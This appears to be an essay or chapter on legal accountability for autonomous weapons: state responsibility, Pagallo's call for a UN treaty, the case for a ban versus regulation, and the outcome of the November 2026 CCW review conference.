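A state can be responsible for an attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The Rome Statute deals with individuals and does not affect the responsibility of states. Under the first Additional Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. In general, a state can be held responsible without proof that an official had a guilty mind.

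Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), thinks it would be difficult to attribute an attack to a state when the machine acted unpredictably. This seems too pessimistic, because an army is part of the state and its officers launched the drone. Proving a violation would be harder than attributing the attack, since the law judges an attack largely by what the attackers could reasonably have known. If the drone had passed proper tests, there might be no violation. Mako is more convincing on the practical problems that state immunity may block victims' claims and that the state may keep the system's design and training data secret.

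Even a successful claim would establish only that the state had done wrong and require it to pay. Pagallo's forecast was about leaders and commanders, and the claim would not show that any of them was guilty.

### Whether robots make the gap larger

Human soldiers can also kill civilians without committing a crime. According to Bo, Kevin Jon Heller made this point in a 2023 defence of autonomous weapons. A soldier who attacks a vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank is not a war criminal, and neither is one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller concludes that a gap in accountability for autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers. He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

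This is a strong reply to the view that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death in war. A human gunner who mistook the bus with the scrap metal for a troop carrier would probably have gone free too.

Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but does not consider it inevitable. Many so-called mistakes come from the whole process of choosing targets, in which everyone can blame somebody else's information. Bo also doubts that anyone can separate human errors from machine errors well enough to compare them. Israel's Lavender system, for example, marked people in Gaza as targets and left the final decision to humans. But a source told *+972 Magazine* that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. If such a target turned out to be a civilian, it would be hard to say whether the human or the program had made the mistake. Sparrow raised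 a similar question in 2007 about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe.

Courts might respond by blaming whoever was nearest. Bo notes that in some aviation cases, responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. An officer who supervises a group of drones could end up in the same position, which Sparrow worried would be unjust to commanders. Bo expects criminal law to concentrate on failures of supervision and on foreseeable risks. When Bo's essay appeared in 2025, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

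Mako's essay for the Lieber Institute shows how unsettled the law remains. Mako first argues that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it assumes that subordinates are human, but later recommends it as a key way to hold commanders liable for foreseeable defects. The first view looks right under the current Rome Statute, and the recommendation would probably need a new rule. Mako also wants weapons to keep logs, which armies could arrange without waiting for a new rule. A record of what the drone detected before it fired would help a court distinguish a design fault from an unforeseeable accident.

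## A ban or a treaty on conditions of use

Since courts cannot close the gaps in criminal responsibility by themselves, Pagallo wants states to agree on the missing rules.

### The agreement Pagallo wants

At the end of his discussion of war in *The Laws of Robots*, Pagallo calls for a UN-sponsored agreement that sets the parameters, clauses and rules of engagement for robot soldiers. The agreement would need a monitoring and verification system that could trace who made a particular decision. His models are the agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and on landmines.

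The parameters for a drone that patrols a road might limit it to attacking armoured vehicles in one area for a few hours. A clause might forbid armies to use it before it had passed certain tests, and the rules of engagement might require an officer to recall it on market days. If it still hit a bus, records of its orders, software and sensor data would help investigators work out whether an engineer, an officer or a minister made the decisive mistake.

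The treaties Pagallo uses as models don't fit this proposal very well. Those on biological weapons (1972), chemical weapons (1993) and anti-personnel mines (1997) are bans. The 1968 treaty on nuclear weapons lets five states keep them and forbids the other members to acquire any. None of these treaties sets out how an army should use a weapon, and a campaigner for a ban on autonomous weapons could cite most of them too.

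A closer model is the 1996 protocol on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. The protocol lets armies lay anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. For example, they must record where their minefields are, and mines scattered from a distance must destroy themselves after a set time.

Verification would be harder for robots than for most of these weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and take samples at a chemical plant, but autonomy depends largely on software. An inspector who had watched a pilot steer one of Ukraine's drones before the June 2025 attack might not have known that it could also keep flying on its own.

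Pagallo's emphasis on tracing decisions avoids part of this problem, because investigators would examine a particular attack afterwards. But the army that made the attack would normally hold the records and might deny that the weapon was its own. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), an opinion piece against a moratorium, concedes that states could use autonomous weapons for attacks that nobody can attribute, like the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It adds that such deception is possible with other weapons too. That is true, but a treaty that relies on tracing decisions would still need a way to deal with such deception.

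### Whether lethal force may ever be fully automatic

Pagallo does not say whether his agreement should allow a machine to kill without a human decision. He took this question from the United Nations, though he is unclear about who asked it. In the book he credits Christof Heyns with a call in 2010 for a group of experts, but cites Philip Alston for the same year.

Alston wrote both reports. In his May 2010 study of targeted killings, he remarked that a drone's missile is like any other weapon. In his August report, he recommended that the UN Secretary-General bring together officials, lawyers, philosophers and roboticists to consider, among other things, whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. Heyns succeeded Alston as special rapporteur that month and presented the August report to the General Assembly in October, which probably explains the mix-up.

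Alston's remark about drones left the question of autonomous weapons open. Heyns went further in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, asking states to suspend the testing, production, transfer and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on an international framework. He told Army Technology that there was no sign of anyone using fully autonomous lethal robots yet, so governments could deal with them in advance, "unlike drones where the genie's already out of the bottle". Such a moratorium is compatible with Pagallo's treaty, since it would last only until states had agreed on the rules. It would also pressure governments to finish the negotiations if they wanted the weapons.

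For Pagallo, full automation is a hard case, and the theories of Dworkin and Hart suggest different ways to deal with it. Dworkin would look for the answer in the principles behind the existing law. A natural candidate is Asaro's argument that distinction and proportionality already require human judgement. If he is right, a new treaty would only confirm existing law. But a lawyer who thinks the main purpose of humanitarian law is to protect civilians could use Dworkin's method to defend robots, provided that they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Dworkin would insist that one of these arguments is wrong, but that does little to help diplomats agree on which one.

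Under Hart's approach, governments would look for a reasonable compromise. They might, for example, let a ship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles, when no sailor could react in time, but forbid machines to choose human targets. Governments that want faster defences would get them, and those that object to machines killing people would get a limit. But a compromise reflects bargaining power as well as good reasons, and the civilians at risk take no part in the negotiations.

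In *Even Angels Need the Rules*, Pagallo writes that one can accept the need for an occasional compromise without adopting the rest of Hart's legal theory. He is also more cautious in calling for an agreement on robot soldiers, which he says "many claim" is necessary, but he gives no sign of having changed his mind.

In the same paper, Pagallo borrows Hart's distinction between primary rules, which govern what people do, and secondary rules, which govern how they make and change the primary ones. This distinction would be useful in a weapons treaty because it suggests that states could agree now on some limits and on a procedure for revising them as the machines change, without having to decide what should be lawful in thirty years.

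Pagallo goes no further in his 2018 paper, where he treats the UN talks only as a debate about human responsibility, although many delegates and campaigners also asked whether armies should have these weapons at all.

### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch (2016) argued for a pre-emptive ban on weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The word "individual" is important because an officer who approves a whole day's operation has some control over the weapon but may know nothing about the particular people it will kill.

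Part of the case for a ban is moral. Heyns wrote in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. The Quillette piece replies that this argument appeals to an intuition, which depends on whether one imagines a robot fighting a human being or a friendly robot fighting an enemy. This reply works well against people who simply find killer robots creepy, but less well against Heyns, who could say that the enemy is also entitled to have a human being decide whether to kill him.

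Human Rights Watch also makes a legal argument based on the Martens Clause, a common provision of humanitarian treaties. Where no agreement covers a case, the clause protects people through established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". So a state cannot assume that a weapon is lawful just because no treaty mentions it. A follower of Dworkin would look for this kind of principle. But lawyers disagree about how much the clause can prohibit by itself, and if it plainly outlawed autonomous weapons, campaigners would have less need for a treaty.

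The best practical argument for a ban is that it is simpler than a long list of conditions. An army that may use autonomous weapons only in suitable places, for a suitable time and against suitable targets can always claim that it met those conditions. There is also a precedent for banning a weapon before any army has used it. In 1995 states added a protocol to the CCW that banned blinding laser weapons, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. But a similar ban on autonomous weapons is less promising, because armies want them much more than they wanted blinding lasers.

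A ban and a treaty on conditions of use can also overlap. Human Rights Watch would permit weapons that stayed under meaningful human control, and that control would have to consist of something like Pagallo's parameters. Pagallo's agreement could prohibit some weapons and set conditions for the rest. The main disagreement is whether any conditions could make it acceptable for a machine to select and attack a human being by itself.

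### The cases for regulation and for gradual practice

*Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, a policy paper by Vincent Müller, comes close to Pagallo's position. Müller, who also helped develop the comparison between robots and bridges, opposes a ban. He recommends technical standards of reliability, especially for distinction and proportionality, and legal standards for allocating responsibility among manufacturers and users. He is more definite than Pagallo about full automation, which he would allow if the machines met these standards.

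The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2012 and 2013 against relying on a grand treaty of either kind. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, as armies automated more tasks to keep up with faster weapons, so there might never be a clear point at which a permitted system became a forbidden one. They also argued that a ban could deprive armies of weapons that spare civilians, and that the least scrupulous states would ignore it. They wanted the United States to develop standards for its own weapons, explain them publicly and work with allies to turn them into shared norms.

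This has a big advantage over a treaty, because an army can start at once and revise its standards when a weapon fails. Armies would also do much of the work in the reviews of new weapons that the first Additional Protocol already requires. But each army would judge itself, often on secret evidence. If an army decided that its drone had met the standard, the families of the people on the bus would have no way to check. Pagallo's demand for verification is strongest here, though he does not explain how to achieve it.

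Both supporters and opponents of a ban have used the accountability gap in their arguments. The gap cannot settle the matter for either side, because states can amend criminal law. If prosecutors cannot charge a minister who sends out untested drones, states could create an offence of recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon. In 2016, Pagallo treats such loopholes as a reason to ask lawyers whether the legal system needs new primary rules. Someone who wants a ban because of the gap therefore has to explain why a new offence wouldn't be enough.

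A new offence, however, would apply only to later attacks, and a war crime added to the Rome Statute would bind only the members that accepted the amendment. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members. A new law also can't make it fair to punish an officer who did everything right, which was Sparrow's worry. So the argument for amending the law removes the gap as a general reason for a ban, but leaves the case in which nobody was at fault. Opponents of a ban can't treat an offence that states might create someday as though it already protected civilians.

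### The negotiations in 2026

CCW members held three informal meetings of experts before starting formal talks in 2017. They now work through a Group of Governmental Experts, which is more diplomatic and less philosophical than the group Alston had in mind. In 2023 the members told the Governmental Experts to draw up, by consensus, the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

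The number of states declaring the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the CCW's review conference in November 2026, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, reported that 98 states favoured a binding agreement.

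The UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament had voted on 29 October, by 163 to 5 with nine abstentions, for a resolution that urged CCW members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. These figures come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the review conference.

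The vote was lopsided, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up proceedings at the start of the conference by disputing the rights of observers. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a document easily and apply it without waiting for ratification, that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. This position is close to Anderson and Waxman's. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead wanted a protocol, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of them.

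The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise between these positions. The experts will meet for ten days a year and write a full document by 2028, again without deciding in advance whether it will be binding. They will also recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, which described a "significant step forward", and reports the campaigners' complaint about the lowest common denominator. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

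Both reactions are reasonable. Drafting a document is progress over listing its elements, but any member will still be able to block a binding result in 2028. The members reached a compromise in Hart's sense only on procedure, since they postponed the disagreement about force.

The conference did formally approve the elements that the experts had agreed on in September. They can be set beside Pagallo's requirements:

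| Pagallo's requirement | Position after the November 2026 conference |
|---|---|
| An agreement under the United Nations | Experts will draft a document by 2028; states have not decided whether it will be binding |
| Parameters for the machines | Suitable limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible |
| Clauses on lawful use | Existing humanitarian law applies; no agreement on new prohibitions |
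| Rules of engagement | Responsible human command and control, but no common set of orders |
| Monitoring and verification | No international inspection system among the measures that 日本時事新聞 describes |
| Tracing who took a decision | People remain responsible and cannot transfer responsibility to a machine |
| Full automation of lethal force | Still open |

The parameters are the closest match. The experts also want safeguards against biased data and "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. These safeguards could help with officers who approve a computer's targets in a few seconds.

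The match is weakest on tracing decisions. Declaring that people remain responsible states the principle Pagallo has defended since 2011, but it doesn't identify the responsible person. An investigator would still need the records, and a court would still need an offence that fitted what the person did.

The elements also exclude attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and the time, so Ukraine's drones over Russia would probably fall outside the definition.

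The ICRC objects mainly to the missing prohibitions. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. It says the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text. Pagallo has his own reason to want that ban, because his rules for makers and commanders work worst when a machine does something none of them could have foreseen.

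A binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it, and several of the most important military powers might stay out. Japan has cited this as a reason to prefer rules that the leading powers accept, even if they are not legally binding. States could instead negotiate outside the CCW so that no single state has a veto, as supporters of the landmine treaty did in 1997. That might produce a stronger agreement much sooner, but if the United States and Russia stayed out, it would not cover two of the armies whose decisions Pagallo most needs to trace. The experts' next session begins on 1 March 2027.
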